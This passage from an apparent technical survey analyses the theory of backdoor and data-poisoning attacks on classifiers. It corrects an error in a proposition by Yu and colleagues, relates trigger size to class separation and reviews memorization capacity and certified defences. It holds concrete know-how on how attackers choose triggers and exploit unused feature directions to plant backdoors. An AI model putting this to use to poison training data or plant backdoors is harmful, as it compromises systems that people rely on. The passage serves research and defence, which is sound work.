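The printed bound exceeds 100%, an impossible training error, for every model class whenever α is below a third, because V can never be more than 1/2. The 98% entry for α = 50% is also too high. The attacker alters at most a fraction α of any training set, even one that consists entirely of target-class examples. If the model class contains a perfect model for the clean data, the counting argument therefore limits the forced error to 50%.

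The assumptions don't exclude these cases. One is the number-line example with η = 0.5, τ = 1, and a class that contains only the rule "predict the target class above 1.5". The complexity of this class is zero, so every assumption holds with V = 0.02. At α = 10%, the proposition would imply that this rule has an error above 498% with positive probability, but the rule gets only the poisoned examples wrong.

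The proof also has a minor gap, because it ends with a complexity of at least V, which doesn't contradict the assumption that the complexity is at most V. Choosing ε slightly below the bound fixes this by making the inequality strict.

Yu and colleagues do not appear to have published a correction. In May 2025, the public record for their preprint listed only the original version of 2 June 2024, and the paper's official conference page shows no erratum. The mistake doesn't affect the main theorems, because their proofs don't rely on Proposition B.2.

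Later researchers have used those main theorems. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) start from one of them to explain why existing triggers work poorly on AI-generated training images. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with a single poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that one poisoned example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model, and they discuss the generalization bounds in Yu and colleagues' work. The algebra mistake doesn't affect how either paper uses that work.

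### What "with probability δ" means

Theorems in this field usually hold with probability 1 − δ, where δ is something like 5%, but Proposition B.2 holds only with probability δ. This is not a misprint, as it matches what the proof establishes. The proof assumes that some model fits well with probability at least 1 − δ, then refutes that assumption. This shows only that, with probability greater than δ, no model fits well.

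A useful guarantee would therefore need a large δ. But the corrected bound is positive only if

$$\delta<\frac{Q\,(\alpha/2-V)}{2\alpha^2},$$

which is at most Q/(4α). For α = 10%, δ has to be below 2.5Q. And Q is extremely small, because it contains a factor of η for every training example. Since η is at most 1/2 and τ is at most 1, Q is never more than 2^(−N).

Here is Q for a training set of only 100 examples, with α = 10%:

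| Target class share η | Overlap constant τ | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.9 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 × 10⁻³⁴ |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ |

In the first row, which is the most favourable, setting δ = Q gives a corrected bound of about 3.3% for a class with zero complexity. The proposition therefore guarantees a forced error above 3.3% with a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. With 50,000 examples and η = 0.1, as in CIFAR-10, Q is at most 10^(−50,000).

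These are lower limits on the probability, so they don't imply that forced error is rare. On the number line with τ = 1 and simple threshold rules, nearly every large training set has a forced error close to αη, though the proposition is too weak to prove this.

#### Why the probability is so small

Much of the loss comes from one crude step. Suppose N = 100, η = 0.5, α = 10% and K = 10, and five of the ten signs are +. The argument requires a training set with exactly five poisoned examples. If the attacker rounds down, this happens whenever the target class has 50 to 59 examples, which has a probability of about 51%.

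Yu and colleagues replace this probability with a lower bound of η^N/α, or about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. They get it by using 1 in place of each binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose which examples belong to the target class. There are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 examples out of 100, so the replacement discards nearly everything. (The assumption that η ≤ 0.5 is there for this step. It ensures that every remaining term is at least η^N.)

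A more careful count could recover most of that. The factor involving τ is harder to remove because the argument matches a whole set of poisoned inputs to clean ones at once, and each poisoned input can introduce another factor of τ. With τ = 0.5 and 1,000 poisoned inputs, the product is about 10⁻³⁰¹. The overlap floor avoids this because it uses the average error over the whole distribution, so τ enters only once.

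#### Unusual training sets

It is also strange that the corrected bound's main term, α/2, doesn't depend on the target class share η. If η = 0.1 and α = 10%, the counting argument normally limits the forced error to about 1% when the model class contains a perfect clean model, but the corrected bound is close to 5% for a simple model class.

The bound refers to very unusual training sets, so there is no contradiction. To force 5% error at this poisoning rate, at least half of the examples would have to come from a class that makes up a tenth of the population. With 100 examples, the probability of this is about 6 × 10⁻²⁴, still far larger than Q (10⁻¹⁰⁰ here). So α/2 − V is not the error to expect from an attack. When η is below 0.5, α/2 is more error than the attacker can normally cause against a model class that contains a perfect clean model.

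### Comparison with the overlap floor

In the number-line example with N = 10,000, η = 0.5, α = 20% and τ = 1, both results start from 10%, because α/2 and αητ are equal. For threshold rules, V is at most about 2.1 percentage points.

The corrected proposition then gives a forced error of nearly 8%, but the probability it guarantees for that error is below 10^(−3,010). The overlap floor gives a smaller forced error, 4.5%, with a probability of at least 95%. The overlap floor is therefore more useful for predicting what will happen to an actual training set.

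The overlap floor and the proposition also treat partial overlap differently. If τ falls from 1 to 0.5, the overlap floor's main term falls by half, to 5%. The proposition's main term stays at 10%, while Q shrinks by a factor of 2^2,000. The size of the proposition's bound is misleading on its own, because less overlap makes the poisoned data easier to fit, but the change appears entirely in the probability.

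The qualitative claim of Proposition B.2 is right. If poisoned inputs cover the clean inputs of other classes, and the model class is too simple to match random signs, no model in the class can fit the poisoned data. The link between fitting conflicting data and matching random signs also holds, and it helps show why expressiveness matters. The overlap floor is a much better guide to the size and probability of the forced error.

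### The limits that Yu and colleagues set

In Remark B.1, just before the proposition, Yu and colleagues write that its conclusion about forced error holds only in some situations. They say that if the trigger is bounded, or if the networks in the class have strong expressive ability, the proposition's conditions will fail and the poison will not cause a large training error. They add that they needn't consider large training errors in their experiments, because they bound the trigger and use a large network. They give no separate proof of either claim.

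The claim about expressive networks is consistent with the corrected bound but not the printed one. The corrected bound is positive only when the complexity V is below α/2, or 0.05 at a poisoning rate of 10%. A class that can fit any labelling has a complexity of 0.5, far above that limit. The printed condition requires 0.5 − 2δα/Q − Vα to be positive. Since V is never more than 0.5, whenever α is below 1 every class, even one that can memorize everything, meets this condition for a small enough δ.

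Whether a network counts as expressive here also depends on how much data there is. For networks of width W and depth D that sort inputs into m classes, Yu and colleagues show that the complexity is at most of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{mW^2D^2}{N}}.$$

For a network with width 100, depth 10 and ten output classes, and with the unstated constant set to 1, this estimate drops below 0.05 only when the training set has more than 4 billion examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000. The estimate is an upper limit, so the true complexity might be lower, but we can't use the estimate to show that a network and dataset of these sizes meet the proposition's condition.

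The claim about bounded triggers is less clear. The proposition's overlap condition doesn't limit trigger size. A small trigger can make τ zero if the classes are far apart, but if they are close together, a small change may move an input from one class to the other. Yu and colleagues don't state how far apart the classes have to be.

Both claims also have a logical gap. The proposition's conditions are sufficient for forced error, but Yu and colleagues never show that they are necessary. If a condition fails, the forced error may still be large. For example, the proposition doesn't apply to the number-line trigger that sends poisoned inputs to between 0.5 and 1.5, because τ is zero. With enough data, though, threshold rules still can't get the training error much below 5%.

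## Does a small trigger prevent forced error?

Yu and colleagues state in the first half of Remark B.1 that a bounded trigger will not cause a large training error. For clean-label attacks, this is true if the limit on the trigger's size is smaller than the distance between the classes and the hypothesis class is flexible enough. For dirty-label attacks, a smaller trigger often causes more training error, because a trigger of size zero leaves plain label noise, while a larger one can separate the poisoned data from the clean data.

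### Clean labels and the gap between classes

Let d be the smallest distance between any clean target input x and any clean non-target input z, and let b be the limit on the trigger's size in the same norm. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|x+P(x)-z\|\ \geq\ \|x-z\|-\|P(x)\|\ \geq\ d-b.$$

If b is less than d, no poisoned input can coincide with a clean non-target input. Both τ and the overlap integral are then zero, so the attack creates no label conflict. A rule makes no mistakes if it predicts the target class for every input within b of a clean target input and gives every other input its clean label.

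On the number line, non-target inputs lie between 0 and 1 and target inputs lie between 2 and 3, so the gap is 1. If the attacker can move an input by at most 0.9, no target input can fall below 1.1, and a threshold of 1.05 still classifies every input correctly. A threshold like this exists for any limit below 1.

The learner does need to be able to move the threshold. Suppose the class contains only the rule "predict the target class above 1.5", and the attacker subtracts 0.9 from a fifth of the target inputs. Those that started between 2 and 2.4 end up below 1.5, so the rule gets 40% of the poisoned inputs wrong. With η = 0.5, the forced error is about 4%, even though the trigger is smaller than the gap. This rule is safe only if the limit on the trigger's size is below 0.5, which is half the gap. Manoj and Blum's margin theorem covers this kind of restriction for linear classifiers.

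#### Limits larger than the gap

Once the limit exceeds the gap, the attacker can force some error, and the maximum grows with the limit. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.2 as before, 10 in every 100 examples are poisoned. If the limit L is between 1 and 2, the attacker can move only target inputs below 1 + L into the non-target region, which is a share L − 1 of the target class. The attacker can therefore force a population error of at most 10% × (L − 1) on the poisoned distribution, which is 2.5% for a limit of 1.25, 5% for 1.5 and 10% for 2.

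But τ stays at zero until L reaches 2, because a smaller trigger can't move any target input down to 0. So for every L between 1 and 2, the conditions of Proposition B.2 fail, as predicted in Remark B.1, but the attack still forces error.

If the classes overlap, d is zero and the distance argument doesn't rule out forced error. Suppose target inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5 instead. The best rule is wrong 25% of the time before any attack. Subtracting 0.1 from a fifth of the target inputs raises this to 26%, so a small trigger can force a little extra error here.

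### How far apart are real images?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between classes in four image datasets. For each training image, they found the closest training image with a different label. They used the L∞ norm, which Yu and colleagues also use to limit the size of their triggers.

The table converts their smallest distances to steps on the 255-step pixel scale. The last three columns show how much distance is certain to remain after an attacker changes one of the two images by 8, 16 or 32 steps.

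| Dataset | Smallest distance | Left after 8 | Left after 16 | Left after 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 188 | 180 | 172 | 156 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 46 | 38 | 22 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 38 | 30 | 14 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 24 | 16 | 8 | none |

For CIFAR-10, even a limit of 32/255 is well below the smallest distance, so an attacker with that limit can't turn any target-class training image into a copy of one from another class. A network class that can fit any labelling of distinct images therefore contains a network with zero training error. Yu and colleagues use a limit of 16/255 in their main CIFAR-10 experiments and 32/255 in some comparisons, so the first half of their remark is a reasonable claim about those experiments. They also attack CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which Yang and colleagues did not measure.

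In SVHN, however, the smallest distance is about 24 steps, so a 32-step trigger might close it. This would help the attacker only with target-class images that have a close neighbour in another class. The attacker would have to turn each one into an exact copy of its neighbour, because a very flexible model class could still fit near-copies. Each exact copy would add at most one mistake.

The SVHN figure also leaves out three of the 73,257 examples. Two are the same image with different labels, and the third is very noisy. The duplicate pair forces one training error on every model even without poisoning, an error rate of about 0.001%. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs and two other very noisy examples.

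Yang and colleagues note that they measured samples rather than the underlying distributions. Some photographs of dogs may look almost exactly like cats but be too rare to appear in these datasets. Distances within the training set are the right measure for forced training error. But τ and the overlap integral describe whole distributions, so these measurements only suggest that both are zero.

#### Why half the gap matters for robustness

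Yang and colleagues studied a different problem, in which an attacker perturbs inputs after training and the model must still classify them correctly. They call data r-separated if examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. They prove that such data always has a classifier that stays correct when any input moves by up to r. Their classifier picks the class closest to the input.

Robustness is a stricter requirement than avoiding forced error because images from any class can move, and the classifier has to work for every possible perturbation. In a clean-label attack, only images from the target class move, and the learner picks a model after the trigger is in the data. At a limit of 32/255 on CIFAR-10, two images that both move could cover 64 steps between them, more than the 54-step gap. So the theorem doesn't guarantee a robust classifier at this limit, but a sufficiently flexible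 model class can still fit the clean-label poison.

Their theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, and a given network class might not contain it. They partly address this by building proof-of-concept neural networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

A backdoor can still work when the limit on trigger size is below the distance between classes. Yu and colleagues added the same random noise pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the target class. With a limit of 16/255, the model gave triggered test images the target label 12% of the time, barely above the 10% that belong to that class. With a limit of 32/255, it did so 99% of the time. Clean accuracy was 91% in both cases. Both limits are below the measured distance between classes, so neither trigger made the data impossible to fit.

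### Dirty labels reverse the effect

If a dirty-label trigger has size zero, the relabeled inputs sit among clean inputs that still have the original label. A larger trigger can reduce this conflict between labels by moving the relabeled inputs away from the clean ones.

This example uses the number line again, with half of the data in each class. The attacker shifts and relabels a tenth of all the data, taken entirely from the non-target class. Every 100 examples now contain 40 clean non-target inputs between 0 and 1, 10 relabeled inputs, and 50 clean target inputs between 2 and 3.

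With no shift, all 10 relabeled inputs conflict with clean ones, which outnumber them four to one, so the forced error is about 10% in a large sample. With a shift of 0.5, the relabeled inputs lie between 0.5 and 1.5. Only half of them are still in the non-target region, and the forced error is 5%. With a shift of 1, the relabeled inputs lie between 1 and 2, so a threshold of 1 classifies every input correctly and the forced error is zero.

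The backdoor works better as the forced error falls. With a shift of 0.5, the best threshold is 1, and adding the trigger to a new non-target input pushes it over the threshold half the time. With a shift of 1, the trigger works every time, and the model still makes no errors on clean data.

The next table compares this attack with a clean-label attack that subtracts the same amount from target inputs. Both attacks alter a tenth of the data. The percentages are the lowest possible population errors on the poisoned distribution.

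| Shift | Clean-label, any rule | Clean-label, threshold rules | Dirty-label, any rule or threshold rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

A clean-label trigger can also overshoot. With a shift of 3, the poisoned inputs land between −1 and 0, where there are no clean inputs. A rule with two cut-offs can fit them but a single threshold can't, so whether the attack forces errors depends on the model class. The direction of the shift also matters in dirty-label attacks. If the attacker relabels non-target inputs and subtracts 1 instead of adding 1, those inputs also land between −1 and 0. A flexible rule again makes no mistakes, but every threshold rule is wrong at least 10% of the time.

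### Larger triggers and unused directions

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, by Ganghua Wang and colleagues, gives a more general theory of trigger size for dirty-label attacks. Their model has two classes. The attacker poisons each training example with probability r, adding the same vector v to its input and labeling it as the target class, whatever its original class. The learner estimates the probability of each label given the input.

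Wang and colleagues assume that the density of each class falls as you move away from its mean in any direction. They also make some mild assumptions about the loss. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between the estimated probability and the true one. Let R be the learned model's average loss on the poisoned distribution, measured against the true probabilities for that distribution. If v is long enough relative to the distance between the class means in its direction, their bounds are

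$$\text{clean risk}\leq\frac{R+H}{1-r},\qquad \text{backdoor risk}\leq\frac{R+H}{r}.$$

H is the chance that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class mean, measured along the trigger's direction. If this chance differs between the two classes, H is the larger value. With r = 5%, the bound multiplies R + H by about 1.05 for clean data and by 20 for backdoor data, so the attacker needs R + H to be very small.

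More training data usually reduces R but doesn't change H. The attacker can reduce H by using a longer trigger. For a Gaussian class with standard deviation 1 along the trigger's direction, H is 4.6% at trigger length 8, 0.27% at length 12 and 0.006% at length 16. H is also lower when the data varies less along the trigger's direction.

In the main result for Gaussian classes, success requires that, as the number of training examples n grows, the poisoned model's risk on both clean and backdoor data shrinks at least as fast as a clean model's risk on clean data. Assuming that learning the poisoned distribution is no slower than learning the clean one, the trigger should point in the direction of least variance, and its squared length must grow in proportion to ln n.

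The logarithm appears because Gaussian tails shrink exponentially with the square of the distance. If the clean risk shrinks like a power of 1/n, the squared length only has to grow like ln n for the tail to shrink as fast. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles ln n, so the required length rises by about 41%. The proof leaves a wide gap between the lengths certain to succeed and those certain to fail. The argument about direction also compares bounds on the risks, which is weaker than comparing the risks themselves.

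A small dirty-label trigger doesn't have to force error if it moves the poisoned data in a direction where the clean data doesn't vary at all. If one pixel is black in every clean image, making it very slightly brighter in the poisoned images separates them all from the clean ones. Wang and colleagues prove that any trigger in such a direction succeeds under their assumptions, however small it is. However, the learner must be able to use tiny differences, which a linear model with a limit on its weights may not be able to do.

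#### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues simulated two Gaussian classes in the plane, with 100 training examples and 20% poisoning. They tried triggers of length 1, 3 and 5 at five angles. Longer triggers gave lower error on both clean and backdoor data. The backdoor error was lowest when the trigger pointed in the direction of least variance, which was perpendicular to the line between the class means.

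They then put a small square patch in the corner of 5% of the training images and varied its pixel value from 1 to 30. Over that range, a ResNet's clean accuracy on MNIST rose from 82% to 99%, and its accuracy on backdoor data from 72% to 99%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82% to 93% and backdoor accuracy from 51% to 99%.

The MNIST results fit the theory better than the CIFAR-10 results. The patch replaces the original pixels, and the corner of an MNIST image is normally black, so a higher pixel value means a larger change. CIFAR-10 images are colour photographs, where a patch with value 1 is nearly black and may differ from the original pixels more than a patch with value 30. The pixel value is therefore a poor measure of trigger size on CIFAR-10.

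Forced error also can't explain all of the lost accuracy. Altering 5% of the examples raises the best model's training error by at most five percentage points. If the class can fit the original clean sample perfectly, the counting argument from nasty noise shows that a model that fits the poisoned data as well as possible misclassifies at most about 10% of that clean sample. The remaining loss on MNIST must come from imperfect training or from poor generalization to new images.

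Another MNIST test fixed the pixel value at 5 and varied the poisoned share. With half of the data poisoned, clean accuracy was 98% and backdoor accuracy was 100%. Relabeling half of the data without a trigger would have created an enormous conflict, so even this faint patch was enough for the network to distinguish most of the poisoned examples from clean ones.

Wang and colleagues say their method extends to clean-label attacks, but they don't work out the bounds. Their advice to use a larger trigger wouldn't work as a rule for avoiding forced error in those attacks, because a clean-label trigger starts with no conflict and can create one as it grows.

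### When the training trigger is too strong

An attacker can use one trigger size in training and another afterwards. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the training trigger gets stronger but the trigger used after training stays the same size. For example, a sticker on a real stop sign is limited in size, but the attacker can edit training images freely.

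On the number line, a stronger training trigger can hurt the attacker. Suppose the later trigger always adds 0.5, and the learner places the threshold in the middle of any empty gap. With a training shift of 1, the relabeled inputs fill the space between 1 and 2, so the threshold is 1 and the later trigger works half the time. With a training shift of 2, the relabeled inputs fall where the clean target inputs already are, so the learner can leave the threshold at 1.5, and the later trigger never works. Neither training shift forces any error.

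Flynn and colleagues analyse this for linear models, including logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights. The two classes are Gaussian and equally common, with the same covariance. The attacker takes a share r of the training set from the negative class, relabels these examples as positive, and adds s·v to each, where v is a direction of length 1 and s is the strength. They assume v is essentially unrelated to the direction separating the classes. The number of input dimensions and the number of training examples grow together at a fixed ratio, whereas classical theory assumes far more examples than dimensions.

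For squared loss, they get a simple formula for the model's average weight in the trigger direction. To leading order, it is

$$\frac{A\,s}{B+D\,s^2},$$

where A, B and D are positive and don't depend on s. The weight rises at first, peaks when s² = B/D, and then falls. If B and D are both 1, doubling s from 1 to 2 reduces the weight from 0.5A to 0.4A. For small r, the peak is at a strength roughly proportional to 1/√r, so an attacker who poisons a quarter as much data needs about twice the strength to reach it.

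This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues, who use the same trigger before and after training. If the trigger used after training also has strength s, its effect on the model's score is s times the weight, or As²/(B + Ds²), which keeps rising as s grows. The effect falls as s grows only when the trigger used after training stays the same size.

Clean accuracy, however, rises with the strength s of the training trigger. The model can fit a strongly marked example easily, so the poison interferes less with what it learns from clean data. As s goes to infinity, with unlimited data and a loss such as the logistic loss, the model approaches the one it would have learned without the poisoned examples. For squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that the model's alignment with the true class difference rises steadily with s. Their proof of a steady rise for other losses is less complete, because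 it combines the limiting result with an argument about one step of gradient descent.

The improvement in clean accuracy depends on limited data. A linear classifier's accuracy depends on the size of its useful signal relative to the noise in its weights. With almost unlimited data, the noise disappears, and making the signal larger doesn't change the predictions. In the CIFAR-10 example, with about 0.32 input dimensions per training example, this noise accounted for 19.7% of the variance in the model's scores, while the trigger direction accounted for less than 0.5%.

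Their experiments used the first two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poisoning and a later trigger of strength 0.5. Logistic regression closely followed the predicted curves. In a ResNet-18 with a 2×2-pixel trigger, averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy also rose, and the attack success rate peaked and then fell. The theory doesn't cover deep networks, so the ResNet results are only empirical evidence of a similar pattern. Both models were easiest to attack in directions where the data varied least, as Wang and colleagues had predicted for their own setting.

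### Limiting poison that has no trigger

Some attackers want only to make the model less accurate and never use a trigger. The relevant limit is then the set of points they are allowed to add. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage by how high points from this set can push the minimum training loss. This is close to forced error, but the loss on a single example can be greater than 1.

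The reasoning is short. Losses are never negative, so the learned model's loss on clean data can't exceed its total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The learner has made that total as small as possible. Therefore

$$\text{clean loss}\ \leq\ \max_{\text{allowed poison}}\ \min_{h\in H}\big[\text{clean loss}(h)+r\cdot\text{poison loss}(h)\big],$$

where r is the number of poisoned points divided by the number of clean ones. If the allowed points can't force a large total loss, they can't do much damage to clean predictions either. This bounds the loss on the clean training data, and a guarantee for new data needs an extra term for sampling error.

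*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea further by bounding the loss that the allowed points could cause for the best linear model on clean data. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, a poisoned point's loss is at most 1 plus the width of the allowed set, measured along the model's weights. With 3% poisoning, the points could add up to 0.09 to the loss if the width is 2, and up to 0.63 if it is 20. The guarantee improves with a smaller allowed set and with clean data that the model can separate easily.

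They also work out the best attack exactly for two Gaussian classes on a line, with equal variances and a simplified linear model. This attack puts all of the poison at the two ends of the allowed interval, with the wrong labels. If this reverses the model's direction, the error rises from 2.3% to 97.7% for classes whose means are four standard deviations apart. Otherwise, the attack only moves the threshold. Reversal is easier when the interval is wider and harder when the classes are better separated.

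The researchers tested four existing attacks on linear models, including the Min-Max attack developed from the 2017 work. All four usually did about equally well on a given dataset, but results varied greatly between datasets. The table shows the strongest result for a support vector machine with 3% poisoning. Separation is the distance between the class means along the model's weights, divided first by the standard deviation and then by the width of the allowed set.

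| Dataset | Clean error | Added error | Separation / deviation | Separation / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 vs 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6 vs 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census data) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4 vs 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish (dogs vs fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
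| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Well-separated datasets were harder to poison. Clean error predicted robustness poorly, since Adult had the highest clean error but was still fairly robust. However, Suya and colleagues calculated separation using only test examples that the clean model classified correctly, which matters most for Adult. They also note that these correlations don't prove that separation causes robustness.

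Poisoning at a 3% rate can add only about three percentage points to the lowest achievable training error. Training error can rise further, as in the Enron result, because a support vector machine minimizes hinge loss, not the number of mistakes. Hinge loss can count one distant mislabeled point as heavily as many ordinary mistakes, so training may produce a model with far more errors than the minimum.

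Shrinking the allowed set helped somewhat. When Suya and colleagues filtered out outlying points from Enron, the ratio of separation to width rose from 0.01 to 0.11. The strongest attack then raised the test error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters. Better features seemed to help more. Suya and colleagues also trained linear models to tell trucks from ships, using features from several CIFAR-10 networks of varying quality. As the features improved, the classes became better separated and the attacks added less error, with a correlation of −0.98.

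## When is a model class too weak to fit clean and poisoned data together?

Poisoned data can force training errors without any conflicting labels if the hypothesis class is too simple. In the number-line example (non-target inputs between 0 and 1, target inputs between 2 and 3, η = 0.5, α = 0.2), suppose the clean-label trigger subtracts 4. The poisoned inputs then fall between −2 and −1. As with the earlier shift of 3, there are no clean inputs where they land, so τ and the overlap integral are both zero.

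From left to right, the labels now run target, non-target, target. A single threshold changes its prediction only once, so it can't match this pattern. The rule "predict the target class above 1.5" gets the 10 poisoned inputs in every 100 examples wrong. A threshold below −2 gets those right but all 50 non-target inputs wrong. The best reversed rule, which predicts the target class below the threshold, gets the 40 untouched target inputs wrong. The forced error is therefore about 10%, the maximum under the counting argument.

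Now let the class contain rules that predict the non-target class inside one interval and the target class everywhere else. The rule with the interval from −0.5 to 1.5 fits all of the data. It also makes no errors on new poisoned data, unlike a network that memorizes conflicting labels.

Even three examples can force every threshold to make an error. If one is a poisoned input, one a non-target input and one an untouched target input, every threshold gets at least one of them wrong. A training set with 1,000 poisoned, 5,000 non-target and 4,000 untouched target inputs contains 1,000 separate triples like this, so every threshold makes at least 1,000 mistakes. By the same reasoning, if a training set contains k separate groups of examples that no model in a class can fit, every model in that class makes at least k mistakes.

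The interval rules remove the training error, but they are vulnerable to the backdoor. Subtracting 4 from a new non-target input gives a value between −4 and −3. The threshold of 1.5 still assigns this value to the non-target class, so the backdoor fails. But any interval rule that fits the training set predicts the target class everywhere to the left of its interval, so the backdoor always works.

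### Memorization capacity

Manoj and Blum developed a general theory of this spare flexibility for dirty-label attacks with two labels. They assume that the model class contains a rule h* that labels every input correctly, and that each label makes up at least 2% of the data. The learner uses empirical risk minimization.

Manoj and Blum represent the trigger as a patch function, which turns one input into another. The patch may be easy to see, but it must not change the true label, so a stop sign with a sticker must still be a stop sign. The attacker chooses a target label t, a patch and a number m, then takes m random inputs from the other class, patches them, labels them t and adds them to the training set. Manoj and Blum require that some model fits all the training data and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model gives label t to at least a fraction 1 − ε of new patched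 inputs from the other class.

Whether this is possible depends on the memorization capacity. Take k non-empty sets of inputs that don't overlap. The class can memorize these sets on top of h* if, for each of the 2^k ways to assign one label to each set, it contains a model that

- gives every input in each set the assigned label, and
- agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1.

The memorization capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist. For a particular attack, only the sets that the attacker's patches can produce matter.

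A set that the class can memorize must have probability zero under the clean distribution. Otherwise, one of its two labels would disagree with h* on some clean data. Manoj and Blum therefore call these sets "irrelevant".

On the number line, let h* be "predict the target class above 1.5". A threshold agrees with h* on clean data if it lies in the gap between 1 and 2. The inputs between 1.2 and 1.4 form a memorizable set, because a threshold of 1.1 gives them the target label and 1.5 gives them the other one. But thresholds can't memorize two separate sets in the gap, since that would sometimes mean giving the target label to the lower set and the non-target label to the higher one. Their capacity is therefore 1. Interval rules can also give either label to the inputs between −2 and −1, independently of what they do in the gap, so their capacity is 2. (This counts intervals that extend forever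 to the left.)

The capacity always lies between zero and the VC dimension. If we pick one input from each of k memorizable sets, the class can label these k inputs in every possible way. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set for which it can do this, so k cannot exceed it.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1 and interval rules have VC dimension 2, so both classes reach the upper limit in this example. If the clean data covered the whole line, any change to the threshold would cause errors on clean data, so the capacity of thresholds would be zero. Their VC dimension would still be 1, because it depends only on the class, not on the data.

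### When a backdoor exists

Manoj and Blum's Theorem 9 shows that a capacity of at least 1, counting only sets that the patches can produce, is enough for a successful attack. Suppose a patch sends the non-target class to a memorizable set. Some model gives label t to that whole set and agrees with h* on clean data, so it makes no training errors. Other models may fit the training set too, and the learner could pick any of them. But with on the order of

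$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

poisoned examples, up to logarithmic factors, any model that fits them all will also give label t to nearly all new patched inputs.

This number doesn't depend on how much clean data there is, so the share of data the attacker must poison shrinks as the clean dataset grows. A capacity of k also lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once, each with its own trigger and target label.

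Positive capacity guarantees only that some permitted trigger works. For example, thresholds on the number line have capacity 1, yet the earlier dirty-label attack, which subtracts 1 from non-target inputs, forces every threshold to make training errors.

Conversely, if the capacity is zero, no attack meets the success conditions (Theorem 10). The proof assumes that an attack succeeds and considers the set of patched inputs. If clean data fall in this set with positive probability, the learned model mislabels most of those clean inputs, so its clean error can't be made small. If clean data fall there with probability zero, h* gives the set one label and the learned model gives it the other. The class can therefore memorize the set, which contradicts its zero capacity.

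#### Zero capacity on a finite training set

A class with zero capacity can still fit its training data without errors. Zero capacity means that no model in the class both agrees with h* on clean data with probability 1 and gives label t to a whole patched set. Fitting a finite sample is much easier. For example, suppose the attacker relabels non-target inputs without changing them. No class can then memorize a set that has positive clean probability, so the capacity for this trigger is zero even if the class contains every possible rule. But a class that contains every rule has one that fits the training data perfectly whenever all of the inputs are distinct.

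To get a lower bound on training error, we need a positive number g such that every model in the class has a population error of at least g on the poisoned distribution. The Rademacher bound on forced error then applies with g in place of αητ. Zero capacity doesn't guarantee such a g, because models might get arbitrarily close to zero error without reaching it.

In a contrived example, the class contains every threshold except exactly 1, and the true rule is "predict the target class above 2". The attacker adds 1 to some non-target inputs and relabels them as the target class. The clean non-target inputs lie below 1 and the relabeled ones lie above it, so every threshold in the class errs with positive probability. But any finite sample has a small gap between the highest clean non-target input and the lowest relabeled one, and some threshold in the class fits in it. That threshold has zero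 training error and the backdoor works, even though the capacity for this trigger is zero.

This is a gap in the proof of Theorem 10, which goes from having models that are almost right to having a single model that is exactly right. The gap doesn't matter when the class contains a model that attains the lowest possible error. The class of ordinary thresholds contains one, since the missing threshold of 1 would fit everything except possibly single points of probability zero.

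### Capacity in three settings

#### Linear classifiers with unused directions

A linear classifier predicts from the sign of a weighted sum of the input's features. Suppose the inputs have d features but the clean data lie in a subspace with only s dimensions, as happens when d − s of the pixels are black in every clean image. Manoj and Blum show that the capacity is at least d − s. With 1,000 features and clean data in a 50-dimensional subspace, an attacker could plant at least 950 backdoors at once.

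Suppose the true rule gives clean images scores between −3 and 3, and the trigger raises one always-black pixel from 0 to 0.1. If that pixel has a weight of 60, the trigger adds 6 to the score, while clean scores don't change because the pixel is zero in every clean image. A triggered image that would have scored between −3 and 0 now scores between 3 and 6, so the classifier puts it in the positive class. Backdoors that use different always-black pixels don't interfere with each other, because each pixel has its own weight.

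Theorem 3 applies this construction to any class whose models output the sign of a weighted sum of fixed functions of the input. The patch must not change the values of the functions that the clean data use, and it must make at least one unused function non-zero, always with the same sign.

The attacker doesn't need to know which directions are unused, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is nearly perpendicular to any given low-dimensional subspace. If the data lies in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, the part of a random unit vector inside that subspace has length about √(s/d), which is 0.1 for s = 100 and d = 10,000. This length must be smaller than the margin γ, the distance between the clean data and the true rule's boundary, so that the trigger doesn't change the true label.

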